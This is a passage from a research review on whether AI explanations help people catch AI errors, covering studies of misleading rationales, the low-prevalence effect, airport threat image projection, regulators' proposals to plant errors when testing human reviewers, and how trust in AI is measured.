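Accuracy was clearly lower at 70 and 55 percent overlap than at 100 percent. It barely changed between 70 and 55 percent, and the researchers could rule out a further drop of ten points or more. They concluded that the harm appears when overlap falls below a threshold somewhere between 100 and 70 percent. They could not say whether 85 percent was already too low, because the data were consistent with anything from a 14.8-point drop in accuracy to a 1.7-point gain.

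The same averages also fit a gradual decline. At 70 percent overlap, participants were already within five points of guessing, so their accuracy could not fall much further. If accuracy had fallen by seven points at each step until it reached the level of guessing, the averages would have been 69, 62, 55 and 50 percent, close to the actual averages.

Individual scores give more support to the idea of a threshold. With fully correct highlights, 23 of 51 participants predicted at least 80 percent of the AI's choices, while many others stayed near chance. At 70 and 55 percent overlap, nobody scored above 75 percent. Less accurate highlights mainly reduced the number of people who worked out how to predict the AI. Even if the harm grows gradually across a group, it may be abrupt for each person because it depends on whether they find a workable rule.

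People with poor highlights did not always realise how little they had learned. At 70 percent overlap, 40 percent of participants agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59 percent of those with fully correct highlights.

The simulated AI always followed its rule, so the experiment separates the effect of a wrong explanation from that of a wrong answer. But every participant saw some highlight, so the results cannot show whether a poor highlight is worse than none. The displaced highlights may have drawn attention away from the decisive part, or they may have been useless. The experiment also measured how well people predicted the AI, not how well they would decide with its help.

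### Wrong answers with convincing reasons

When the AI is wrong, an explanation that matches its answer can do more harm than one that doesn't. In the bird study, experts who had first named a bird correctly and then saw the AI's wrong answer kept their own in 57 percent of cases when the example pictures did not match the AI's label, but in only 29 percent when all three did. The study found no such pattern for written descriptions.

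That gap has another possible cause. In about 60 percent of the cases where both the label and the pictures were wrong, the pictures matched the bird participants were looking at. For example, when the AI called a Tennessee Warbler an Orange-crowned Warbler, all three pictures showed Tennessee Warblers. Experts may have resisted the wrong label because the pictures supported their own answer, rather than because they recognised a bad explanation.

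Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, used mathematics, physics and chemistry problems that participants could rarely solve themselves. The problems came from the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology. High school graduates judged whether answers by DeepSeek R1, a language model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, were correct. Each participant saw four right and four wrong answers and earned 25 cents per correct judgment.

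The researchers randomly assigned 25 people to each of five formats. One group saw only the answer. The other four also saw either the model's raw reasoning, a summary of that reasoning, an argument that the answer was right, or arguments for and against the answer. Other language models wrote the summaries and arguments.

| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgments |
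|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Raw reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

People accepted the fewest wrong answers when they saw arguments for and against, and this format tied with raw reasoning for the most correct judgments. Palod and colleagues conclude that only this format made people better at telling right answers from wrong ones, while the others mainly led them to accept more answers.

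Their figures do not fully support this. People were about equally good at telling right from wrong answers with two-sided arguments (d′ = 0.54) and raw reasoning (0.57), and much worse with the answer alone (0.16). Compared with raw reasoning, the two-sided format mainly made people more reluctant to accept any answer. People who saw summaries also accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones than people who saw no explanation. Only the one-sided argument led people to accept more wrong answers than the answer alone did, and only by four points.

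The researchers' measure of "false trust" also needs careful interpretation, because it is the share of accepted answers that were wrong. It was 47.3 percent when people saw the answer alone, 43.9 percent with the one-sided argument, and 40.9 percent with arguments on both sides. The explanations led people to accept more answers overall, but a smaller share of those answers was wrong.

The differences are also small for groups of this size. People accepted wrong answers 54.2 percent of the time without an explanation and 46.9 percent of the time with two-sided arguments. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about three times in ten, even if every judgment were independent.

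Participants' opinions suggest why one-sided arguments are risky. In 83 percent of cases, they said the argument for the answer helped them understand how the AI reached it, although a different model wrote the argument afterwards. They said the same of the raw reasoning in only 56.5 percent of cases. When they found the raw reasoning helpful, they accepted the answer 86.7 percent of the time, but only 55.8 percent of their judgments were correct.

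A two-sided explanation has its own weakness, because it includes an argument against the answer even when the answer is correct. In one example, the AI had solved an integral correctly. The argument against its answer listed possible mistakes, such as forgetting a factor of one half, but identified none in the solution. A reader who took the list as evidence of an error would reject a correct answer.

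Random assignment isolates the effect of the format in this study, but not the effect of a false explanation. Any argument for a wrong answer to a mathematics problem must contain a mistake or a gap, so wrong answers came with faulty arguments. To separate the effect of a wrong answer from that of a faulty argument, researchers would need wrong answers accompanied by true reasons, like the accurate tags on the post that condemns calling immigrants parasites.

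### Biased models in medicine

An earlier trial, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023), tested whether explanations protect clinicians from an AI that the researchers had deliberately biased. Hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 US states read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause in each case was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. According to The Hospitalist, 226 clinicians saw the AI's predictions with image-based explanations, and 231 saw the predictions alone. HealthDay (2023) reported that two cases without AI input provided a baseline.

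Jabbour and colleagues found that accuracy rose 4.4 percentage points above the baseline with standard predictions and explanations, but fell 11.3 points below it with systematically biased predictions. Explanations did not prevent this drop.

The gain of 4.4 points combines the effects of the predictions and the explanatory images, and the loss of 11.3 points measures the harm from biased predictions, so neither figure isolates the effect of the explanations. The fair test compares the randomly assigned groups when both saw biased predictions. In that comparison the images did not clearly protect clinicians from the bias, though this does not show that they made anything worse. The clinicians were also judging written cases, and they might have looked more closely at the images if a real patient's treatment had depended on it.

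Later work has also found that explanatory images improve accuracy little beyond the AI's answer alone. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5 percent alone to 87.7 percent with the AI's prediction. Adding a heatmap raised it to 88.5 percent, but this increase was not statistically significant. The surgeons always saw the heatmap after the prediction, so even this small gain could have come from looking at the scan again.

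An average effect near zero can also hide opposite effects that cancel out. In Kayser and colleagues' chest X-ray study, for example, good explanations helped with some right suggestions but made a wrong one more convincing.

### Explanations and innovation proposals

In 2026, news reports described a study in which written explanations led people to follow an AI's wrong decisions about innovation proposals. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane and Boussioux, 2025) reports the field experiment, in which 228 evaluators made 3,002 decisions about which of 48 proposals should advance in a competition. Some evaluators worked without AI, some saw only its recommendation, and some saw the recommendation with written reasons.

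The proposals were entries to the 2024 Global Health Equity Challenge, run by MIT Solve, which supports projects with a social purpose. GPT-4 produced the recommendations and the reasons for them, according to UMass Amherst. Lane and Boussioux found that explanations increased reliance on the AI without strengthening people's own judgment. They link this to the mental effort of screening many proposals quickly.

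According to the news reports, people were more inclined to follow wrong recommendations when the AI gave reasons. APH Networks' *When AI explains its decision, humans may stop thinking independently* reports that evaluators rejected promising ideas and approved ones that independent experts considered poor, and that they made better decisions when they saw no reasons. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, also reports that explanations may lead to worse decisions than recommendations alone.

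Comparing recommendations with and without reasons isolates the effect of adding an explanation. A comparison with people who worked without AI would mix that effect with the effect of the recommendation. But the reasons were not randomly assigned to be true or false, so the study cannot show whether false reasons did more harm than true ones. It mainly concerns how persuasive an explanation can be when the answer is wrong.

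"Wrong" is also less definite here than in a mathematics problem. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment* says that four human experts provided the benchmark for correct decisions. Experts can disagree about an untested idea, and a proposal they reject may later succeed. If some explanations pointed out real weaknesses that the experts had missed, sensible changes of mind would count as errors.

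The evaluators' experience also matters, because experts and non-experts in the bird study reacted differently to the same explanations. Wright describes all 228 evaluators as experienced, but the Harvard Business School AI Institute counts 72 experts and 156 non-expert community screeners. An average over all of them therefore reflects non-experts more than professional reviewers.

### When explanations help people reject wrong answers

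Explanations can also protect people from wrong answers. This happened in Vasconcelos and colleagues' hardest mazes, where the explanation visibly showed a path going through a wall, and in Kayser and colleagues' study, where one wrong diagnosis came with a poor explanation. Both explanations contained a clue that the answer was wrong, and people could check it against something in front of them.

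An explanation of a wrong answer may have to look unconvincing to be useful. If a model misidentifies a bird because it matched a branch in the background, highlighting the branch reveals the mistake to a reviewer, while a fluent defence of the same answer from a second model would hide the mistake.

Palod and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Kim and colleagues that fits this account. Explanations made people rely more on a language model's answers, whether right or wrong. People relied less on the wrong answers when they had sources to check or saw inconsistencies that gave them a reason for doubt.

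But many explanations offer no such clue. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Alufaisan and Marusich, 2020) compared decisions people made without AI, with its predictions, and with both predictions and explanations. Predictions tended to improve accuracy. People could tell to some extent when the AI was wrong, but explanations did not significantly change how well they could tell. This comparison isolates the effect of adding an explanation, but not the effect of the explanation being right or wrong.

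Even an explanation that people can check may not expose a wrong answer that looks like the right one. *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (2022) lists the birds whose wrong labels people most often failed to reject. With one kind of explanation, 21 people accepted "Western Gull" for a California Gull, and 12 accepted "American Crow" for a Fish Crow. Someone who cannot tell these species apart may take a picture of the wrong one as proof that the AI is right.

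## Does behaviour in the study predict behaviour at work?

Behaviour in the study predicts behaviour at work only roughly. Reviewers at work probably miss more errors than they would in a study, mainly because errors at work are rarer and nobody has just asked the reviewers about them. Other features of studies, such as using untrained participants, can make reviewers look worse than they would be at work. The experiments described so far don't show how much these effects offset each other.

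### Rare errors are easier to miss

Many studies plant errors in a fifth to a half of their items. At Snapchat, 20 percent of the tagged posts had wrong tags, and in the radiology pilot half of the drafts contained planted errors. Psychologists have found that people searching for something miss it more often when it is rare, which they call the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that in the first visual search experiment on this, by Wolfe and colleagues in 2005, participants missed 7 percent of targets when half of the displays contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent did.

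Later experiments found the low prevalence effect with driving hazards, X-ray images of baggage and mammograms. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* examines it in moving displays. Trained radiologists and airport screeners also show the effect.

Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, distinguish three possible causes of the effect. When targets are rare, people may stop searching sooner, demand more evidence before they call something a target, or look less at things that resemble one. By analogy, a moderator who has seen 200 correct sets of tags may stop reading them, or may see an odd tag and let it pass.

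Hit rates from studies with many planted errors are therefore probably too high for workplaces with few. The effect may differ in size for moderators, because they have to compare a false tag with the post, whereas a searcher recognises the right letter at once. Among the annotation studies, the DALPHI experiment came closest to testing the effect, but even its most accurate suggestions were wrong one time in ten.

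Researchers could randomly assign reviewers to queues in which 2, 10 or 40 percent of rationales are faulty, and compare hit rates on the same faulty items. At 2 percent, a reviewer would have to check 1,000 items to see 20 faulty rationales, which would take about five hours at the Snapchat moderators' average of 18 seconds per post. Researchers could instead give 200 reviewers 100 items each. That would produce 400 judgments of faulty rationales, enough to estimate the group's hit rate but not any one person's.

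In short sessions, reviewers might not have time to learn that errors are rare. Becker and colleagues dealt with this by starting each condition with 50 practice displays, 10 percent of which contained a target. Studies of rationales could use a similar practice block.

### Looking for errors because someone asked

People who use an AI at work usually want to finish a task. Blanchard and colleagues point out that these users are not there to judge whether its answers are true, and people seldom check the truth of what they hear unless something prompts them. A study that asks about errors prompts people to check, so it probably overstates how many errors they would notice unasked.

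The effect may depend on how specific the prompt is. In one experiment that Blanchard and colleagues review, a warning that "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. In another, descriptions of where an AI tended to fail helped people detect its errors in three tasks. A question such as "Is the target tagged correctly?" could therefore inflate the hit rate more than a general notice that tags may be wrong.

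The form of the question matters too. Becker and colleagues describe an experiment in which people picked the item that most resembled the target, instead of deciding whether a target was present. The low-prevalence effect disappeared, but it came back when other researchers added a second question, whether the chosen item was a target. Reviewers might likewise do well if a study asked them to pick the most doubtful tag in each rationale. At work they would still have to decide whether that tag was wrong, and most of the time it wouldn't be.

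Knowing that someone is watching may also make people more careful. In another experiment that Becker and colleagues cite, video recording improved detection overall, but people still missed more targets when targets were rare. In the 1998 peer review trial, reviewers who did not know they were in a study performed about as well as the others. But their task was already to look for faults, whereas a moderator who only has to rule on a post has less reason to inspect its tags.

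To reduce this bias, researchers can plant errors in an ordinary task and record what reviewers do without asking them about errors. If the software logs when a reviewer opens a source, changes a tag or writes a complaint, researchers can distinguish people who never checked from people who checked and found nothing. Most studies that Blanchard and colleagues reviewed recorded only whether people ultimately relied on the AI.

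### Short sessions and small rewards

A person who pays attention for 15 minutes may not do so for a whole shift. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) studied 60 people who searched for targets that appeared in either 10 or 50 percent of displays, and attributes most misses of rare targets to mind wandering. If attention drifts more over a long shift, a short study will overstate the share of errors that reviewers catch at work.

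But short sessions can also understate performance, because people are still learning the task. The Snapchat moderators became faster with practice, so their first posts would have understated their usual speed. Researchers can spread a study over several days and randomize the order of the errors. A hit rate that falls within each day would suggest fatigue, while one that rises from day to day would suggest learning.

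Low stakes may make participants careless. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that people found rare targets faster and more accurately when rewards were unequal than when they were equal. When reward favoured one target and frequency favoured another, frequency had the stronger effect. So a bonus for each error found might make participants more careful without making up for the rarity of errors. Bonuses also had mixed effects in the maze and emissions studies.

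Reviewers have more at stake at work, but this does not always encourage them to correct the AI. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (European Data Protection Supervisor, 2025) describes an algorithm that Poland's public employment service used between 2014 and 2019 to sort job seekers into three categories. Advisers could override it, but they had heavy workloads and too little training, and some managers discouraged or forbade overrides. An adviser who caught every planted error in a study might still have let real errors pass in that job.

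Researchers can bring some of these pressures into the study. They could randomly give some reviewers a quota, or require a written reason for each override, and see how many fewer errors those reviewers correct. Fear of a manager is harder to reproduce, and tests inside the workplace may be the only way to measure its effect.

### Different people, different evidence

Crowdworkers are cheaper and easier to recruit than moderators or doctors, but they usually know less about the rules. They tend to miss errors that only an expert would recognise, so a study that uses them will understate how many errors trained staff would catch. In the emissions study, for example, participants missed most of the figures that broke the accounting rules, though an accountant might have caught them.

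Trained professionals still miss things. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 30 percent among radiologists. Researchers who can't recruit enough professionals can have a few review the same items as the crowdworkers. If the professionals catch more misapplied rules than the crowdworkers but no more missing tags, the crowdworkers' results may still be useful for missing tags.

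Studies also tend to give reviewers everything they need to find an error, while employers may not. In the emissions study, reviewers had the company's table for comparison. At work, a reviewer may see only a risk score. *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a draft by the Dutch data protection authority, gives the example of a score of 0.5 with no indication of what it is based on or how it compares with other scores. Even a careful reviewer could not tell from this that the score should have been 0.3.

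The bias can go the other way if staff have information that a study leaves out. A moderator who can open the rest of a conversation may discover that an apparent insult is a joke between friends, while a participant who sees only one post cannot. The Dutch authority suggests going through the process with an assessor to learn what is on the screen when they decide. Researchers could do this before designing a study, reproduce that screen in it, and report hit rates separately for errors that staff could check and errors that they could not.

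### Can planted errors spoil trust in good advice?

Noticing a planted error may also change how a reviewer treats the AI afterwards. In 2015, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey reported that people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts, including mistaken ones, were less willing to rely on it, even when it had outperformed a human forecaster. They called this algorithm aversion. A reviewer who has just seen an absurd tag may likewise start to doubt correct ones.

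If obvious errors make reviewers warier, a study with many of them will overstate how often reviewers reject good advice at work. It may also overstate how many errors they catch, since warier reviewers flag more advice, whether it is right or wrong.

The evidence on rationales is mixed. In the moral reasoning experiment by Park and colleagues, an invented detail lowered trust even when the verdict was right. But each participant judged only one item, so the experiment does not show whether the distrust would have carried over to later items. In the studies of emissions figures and face boxes, early errors made little difference to how people treated later output.

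*Human supervision and decision support systems* (2024), by the French data protection authority CNIL, describes two rigid attitudes in the workplace: accepting a system's suggestions blindly and rejecting them on principle. The EDPS cites an audit of Viogén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, which found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95 percent of cases. That figure alone doesn't prove blind acceptance, since the recommendations may usually have been right.

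Seeing injected errors may make reviewers more suspicious of correct AI rationales. Researchers can test this by giving one group only clean rationales and another group the same rationales with some errors mixed in, then checking whether the second group rejects more of the clean ones. Randomly varying when the first obvious error appears would show whether the suspicion fades.

### Fictional guns in real luggage

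Airports have the best-documented system of planted errors on the job. Threat image projection adds a stored X-ray image of a weapon or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag. If the screener reports the threat, the software immediately reveals that it was fictional. Many countries require such a system, according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022).

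It measures each screener's hit rate on fictional threats. At the European airport that Riz à Porta and colleagues studied, screeners averaged 88 percent. At many airports, EU rules require screeners who fall below a minimum to take further training and pass an image test before they return to work.

As with other hit rates, a screener can raise this score by stopping more bags. The score also does not guarantee that screeners would catch real threats equally often. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites a miss rate as high as 95 percent among baggage screeners. The two figures come from different sources and are not directly comparable, but they show how far a good score on projected images may be from performance under other conditions.

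One reason for a gap may be that the fictional threats look fake. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 professional screeners to rate 600 projected images from the airport's records. The screeners judged that 24 percent had visible faults, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, and that 26 percent showed an unlikely scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. They found at least one of these problems in 34 percent of the images. The figure was 65 percent for threats projected onto loose items in a tray and 8 percent for threats inside baggage.

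Screeners could therefore learn to spot the projection instead of the weapon. The ratings may exaggerate this risk, because the participants had first spent an hour learning about the possible faults. When asked only whether an image looked artificial, they said yes for 14 percent of images. Riz à Porta and colleagues conclude that the system still serves its purpose but needs more realistic images.

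### Do planted targets keep people alert?

Threat image projection is also meant to keep screeners alert, since they would otherwise almost never see a weapon. The EDPS recommends it as a model for people who oversee automated decisions because the threats come at unpredictable moments and the screener gets instant feedback. Becker and colleagues tested the idea in the laboratory.

In their first experiment, 102 students searched for a letter T among similar shapes. The T appeared in 10 percent of 250 displays. In one version, the researchers mixed in another 50 displays that all contained a T, and circled the T after the student answered. Students who got these extra displays found more of the Ts in the original 250 than they did without them, and false alarms stayed below 2.2 percent. An earlier method, which used bursts of frequent targets, had raised false alarms as well as hits.

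The extra displays made up one in six of all displays and raised the share with a target from 10 to 25 percent. Few employers would want planted errors to make up a sixth of a moderator's queue, and a smaller share might have less effect.

The benefit was also narrow. In a second experiment, students searched for either a T or an O. When all the planted targets were of one kind, students became better at finding only that kind. Eye tracking in a third experiment showed that students looked first at shapes that resembled the target the researchers had planted more often, which may explain the narrow benefit. They did not look at more shapes before giving up. A fourth experiment indicated that the benefit came from making the target seem more common, rather than from feedback alone.

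For rationales, this suggests that planted errors might train reviewers to look for only one kind of fault. A moderator who often sees false target tags could get better at catching them and still overlook dropped tags. If omissions are the most common natural error, as in several collections of AI mistakes described earlier, a programme that plants only false tags would not address the main problem. Planting several types of error, in proportions close to the real ones, would be safer.

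### Where the comparison with airports fails

A screener has to study the X-ray image because it is the only evidence about what is in the bag, but a moderator can read the post and rule on it without looking at the tags. A moderator who misses a wrong tag has therefore not necessarily stopped paying attention, and planting more errors might just teach moderators to spend time on tags they don't need for their decisions.

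Airports can also reuse the same stored image of a gun in thousands of bags, because a gun is dangerous whatever else is in the bag. A tag is right or wrong only in relation to its post, so someone has to check each altered rationale against the post it was written for.

Threat image projection also only adds things, so it doesn't train or measure the ability to notice that something is missing, such as a dropped tag.

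Finally, a screener who finds a weapon knows what to do with the bag, but a moderator who notices a wrong tag on a post that does break the rules may reasonably approve the verdict and move on. To record that the moderator noticed the error, the software would have to ask about the tag separately, and asking would again affect the moderator's behaviour.

### What regulators suggest

Several European regulators suggest tests of human reviewers that resemble threat image projection. *Human review*, guidance from the UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), lists "mystery shopping" as an option to consider, separately from the ways to meet the regulator's expectations. It describes exercises "where deliberately misleading information is provided if the human disagrees with the AI", which are meant to ensure that the reviewer's input is meaningful. It is unclear whether the misleading information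 should come after a disagreement or test whether the reviewer will disagree.

The Dutch authority's draft states that an organisation may regularly introduce misleading data or outputs on purpose and check whether the assessor detects the errors and disagrees. The authority also suggests having assessors make some decisions without the algorithm, and adding randomly chosen people to the cases the algorithm selected, so that assessors cannot assume every selection is justified. *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (2025), from the Dutch government's Digital Government, announced in July that the authority had developed guidelines on human intervention.

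The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) goes further than its earlier advice on simulated anomalies. It proposes regular "red team" injections of anomalies, with a record of how accurately and quickly operators respond, provided the tests don't harm operators' performance or affect individuals. The checklist is meant for EU institutions to assess themselves, and the EDPS notes that it is not a formal test of compliance.

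This advice covers misleading data, outputs or anomalies in general, so an organisation could follow it by planting only wrong answers and never learn whether its reviewers notice faulty explanations for correct answers. It also sets no minimum hit rate like the one for airport screeners. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a wider problem, which is that nobody has yet clearly defined when oversight counts as effective under the EU's AI Act.

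Testing staff can also change how they work. The Dutch authority warns that monitoring may make assessors less willing to question an algorithm. In the Polish employment service, a handbook told staff that the system recorded every change and, fearing punishment, they rarely overruled the algorithm. A test that penalises only missed errors could have the opposite effect and encourage staff to flag anything doubtful. Employers would need to include items without errors and count false alarms. They could reduce fear by using the results to improve training or the interface before judging individuals.

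### The ethics of hidden errors

A planted error works only if the reviewer does not know where it is, so these studies involve some deception. The harm this can do depends on who the participants are, what they learn from the errors, and where the errors end up.

*How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (Ozturk, Rajapaksha and colleagues, September 2026) reports a study in which 115 pupils, from primary to high school, wrote instructions for their own chatbots and tested them. Another AI model graded the instructions for clarity, specificity and coherence. If any grade was low, the system rewrote the chatbot's reply to be materially wrong but still fluent. The pupils could not switch this off, and nothing on the screen revealed it.

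The researchers wanted pupils to see plausible errors because the workshops were partly about how chatbots make things up. A university ethics board approved the study, parents gave written consent, and the children agreed to take part. But pupils without consent for the research did the same activities, so they may also have received altered replies.

One pupil's account shows how such a design can leave a pupil with a false belief. After the chatbot had made many errors, the pupil added a rule telling it to double-check its information, and reported that this "helped a lot". The rule may have worked as the pupil thought. Or it may have raised the grade for the instructions, which would have stopped the researchers' system from rewriting answers to add errors. In that case, the pupil would have come away with too much faith in a simple instruction.

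A debriefing could have corrected this by explaining which errors the system had added and why they stopped. Ozturk and colleagues describe the consent process but no debriefing. The workshops taught pupils that fluent answers can be wrong and gave them tools for checking facts, which offers some protection against believing a particular false reply but would not explain why their chatbot had improved.

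For adults too, a debriefing should both disclose that some explanations were false and correct them. The people who read wrong descriptions of architectural styles later described those styles less accurately. Researchers can show participants each altered explanation next to the correct one, then ask a few questions to check that they have understood the correction. Participants who leave an online study early should get the same information by message.

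Planted errors can also get into records that other people use. The classroom researchers later scored chatbot replies from 1,568 message turns for how well they matched the pupils' designs. They do not describe first removing the replies that the system had rewritten to be wrong, so some chatbots may have scored badly because of those planted errors.

The consequences would be worse in a workplace. If a moderator approves the removal of a real post along with a planted tag that names the wrong target, the post's author might receive that false reason and base an appeal on it. If the company also trains its filter on approved tags, the filter could learn the mistake. The ICO lists mystery shopping under a measure meant to stop human review from introducing errors into an AI's later decisions, but a badly run exercise could introduce such errors itself.

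Employers can avoid most of this by using closed or invented cases, or by holding back each live case until the software has restored the correct rationale. They need a separate list of the planted errors so they can remove them from case files, performance statistics and training data. Airports solve the immediate problem by telling screeners at once when a threat they detected was fictional, but reviewers also need to be told at once about planted errors they missed.

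Employers can also tell staff in advance that some errors are planted, without revealing which. In a one-off study, this notice might bias the result by making people more careful than usual. If planted errors are a permanent part of the job, that extra care is too, and the test measures people under their normal working conditions.

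## What can the results show about trust in AI rationales?

When reviewers overlook planted errors, it is tempting to conclude that they trust AI explanations too much. That conclusion needs four premises:

1. A competent reviewer could have found the errors.
2. Reviewers who missed an error did not examine the rationale closely.
3. Reviewers who did not examine the rationale closely trusted it.
4. They trusted it more than it deserved.

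A low hit rate doesn't establish any of these by itself.

### Missing an error without being careless

Some errors are too hard for a study's participants to notice. In the emissions study, for example, most participants accepted figures that broke accounting rules they probably didn't know.

To estimate how many misses come from difficulty, researchers can compare ordinary reviewers with experts and with reviewers who have more reason to try. Suppose crowdworkers miss 45 of 100 planted errors. Experts with plenty of time miss 15. Other crowdworkers, who earn a bonus for each error they find and lose money for each false alarm, miss 30. If everyone else also misses the errors that the experts miss, 15 of the 45 misses involve errors that are too hard or too ambiguous for anyone. Another 15 reflect a lack of knowledge or skill, since crowdworkers miss those errors even when they try. More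 effort would have prevented the remaining 15.

People can also read closely and still miss an error. In the moral reasoning experiment, a participant might have mentally filled in a deleted step without noticing it was missing. Others may see a fault and say nothing because they consider it trivial or have already made up their minds, like the peer reviewer who stopped after finding three fatal flaws.

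### Ignoring a rationale is not trusting it

Suppose two moderators judge the same 100 posts, 20 of which have wrong tags, and neither reports any of the wrong tags. Ten of those 20 posts are acceptable, but their tags wrongly indicate a violation. The first moderator reads only the posts and correctly approves nine of the ten. The second reads only the tags and calls all ten violations. Both have a hit rate of zero for wrong tags, even though only the second relied on the tags.

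If reviewers do worse on those ten posts with wrong tags than a control group that sees the posts without tags, the tags have misled some reviewers. At Snapchat, accuracy on such posts did not fall measurably. So even if the moderators had overlooked most of the wrong tags, that would have been weak evidence that they trusted the tags.

Skipping a rationale can also be sensible. Fok and Weld distinguish two standards for judging reliance. The outcome-graded standard requires people to follow the AI whenever it turns out to be right and reject it whenever it turns out to be wrong. The strategy-graded standard requires them to follow it whenever it is likely to do better than they would. Fok and Weld imagine two identical loan applications that receive the same AI recommendation. One borrower repays the loan and the other defaults. Following the AI counts as appropriate in only one of these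 cases under the outcome-graded standard, although the loan officer could not tell them apart.

The mistakes in this example are excusable because nobody could have foreseen them. Planted errors usually leave a clue on the screen, so a reviewer who misses one that was visible at a glance has less of an excuse. But reviewers also learn where errors tend to occur. A moderator may know that a filter often mishandles quotations but seldom plain insults, and so check the tags only on posts that quote someone. If researchers plant half their errors in plain insults, this moderator will miss many of them, even though the strategy works well with the real filter.

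### Did reviewers expect too few errors?

A reviewer who expects 2 percent of the filter's tags to be wrong is well calibrated if 2 percent of them are. If researchers secretly raise the share to 20 percent, the reviewer's expectation becomes wrong because of the study. Researchers can ask reviewers how many of the next 100 rationales they expect to be faulty, then compare the answer with both the share of planted errors and the error rate found in an audit of the real system.

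Noticing an AI's errors doesn't show how much people trust it either. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about false but plausible statements by language models. Among the 187 who used such models, 49 percent said these hallucinations had not changed their trust, 20 percent reported a minor loss of trust, and 31 percent a significant loss. Unchanged trust could be high or low, since some respondents had been sceptical from the start.

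Trust also varied with the situation. One person trusted the information completely if a mistake would be harmless, but only 70 to 80 percent if it had to be correct. A rating from a low-stakes study might therefore not describe the same person's trust at work. The survey included an example of a hallucination, and two participants wrote that it had made them more doubtful. Ryser and colleagues relied on what people said about themselves, so they could not check whether those who reported unchanged trust used AI answers as before.

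### The best case for planting errors

These problems arise when researchers infer trust from a missed error. They can instead measure trust and see whether it changes with the quality of the rationale. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2021) explains why this is the right kind of test. In its account, people trust an AI if they believe it will keep a contract and accept the risk that it won't. The contract is whatever they trust the AI to do, such as giving correct answers or treating two groups of people equally. The AI is trustworthy if it can keep the contract, and people's trust is warranted if the AI's trustworthiness causes it.

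Suppose a company with a large budget builds both an accurate model and an attractive interface. Someone who trusts the model because of the interface is right to expect good answers, but their trust is unwarranted because it wouldn't fall if the model got worse. Jacovi and colleagues cite a case in which an interface increased doctors' confidence in a tool without significantly increasing their accuracy.

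One proposed test of whether trust is warranted is to measure people's trust in a model, change how trustworthy the model really is, and measure their trust again. To do this, researchers could handicap the model or replace it with one that is always right. The more people's trust changes in response, the more of it was warranted.

Planting errors in randomly chosen rationales is a version of this test. In the moral reasoning experiment, participants who saw a right verdict gave lower trust ratings if the chain contained an invented detail. Since the researchers assigned the chains at random, the detail probably caused most or all of the difference. Some participants' trust therefore depended on the quality of the reasoning, even though about half did not flag the invented detail.

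Editing a rationale doesn't change the model, so what a drop in trust means depends on the contract, that is, on what the moderator trusts the AI to get right. Losing trust is the right response to a false tag if the moderator trusts the tags to be true of the post, because the false tag breaks that contract. It doesn't break the contract if the moderator trusts only the verdict to be correct, since the verdict may still be right. A bad reason can justify doubting a verdict, but it can also lead the moderator to reject good advice.

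A moderator may also trust the tags to show how the filter reached its verdict. Neither version of the tags at Snapchat showed this, because people wrote the original tags and the researchers then altered some of them. Studies should therefore test separately whether reviewers trust that the tags are accurate, that the verdict is right, and that the tags reflect how the filter reached it.

Trust might also fall because editing a rationale made its wording clumsy. To check this, researchers could show another group correct rationales with equally clumsy wording. If trust falls just as much, reviewers are responding to appearance, like the people who trusted a model because of its interface.

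### Trust with nothing at stake

On this account, someone who loses nothing if the AI fails is not trusting it. Jacovi and colleagues compared seven datasets that researchers often use to study explanations of language models' answers. They considered how long the texts took to read and how serious a mistake would be. In only two or three, the texts took long enough to read and mistakes would be serious enough for trust to be a meaningful question.

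*How to Evaluate Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Vereschak, Bailly and Caramiaux, 2021), a review of 83 papers, draws a similar distinction. It describes trust as an attitude that requires positive expectations and vulnerability, meaning an uncertain outcome that could be bad for the person. Without vulnerability, it calls the attitude confidence. For example, a patient who takes a mild medicine for a minor complaint is confident in the doctor, while one who accepts a treatment with serious side effects trusts the doctor.

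Only 22 of the 83 papers defined trust. Twelve studies gave participants nothing to lose. Of the 65 quantitative studies, 20 used real consequences, such as money or a delay after a wrong answer, and more used imaginary ones, such as game points or a simulated car crash. Participants in one simulated emergency evacuation rated its credibility at 1.5 out of 7.

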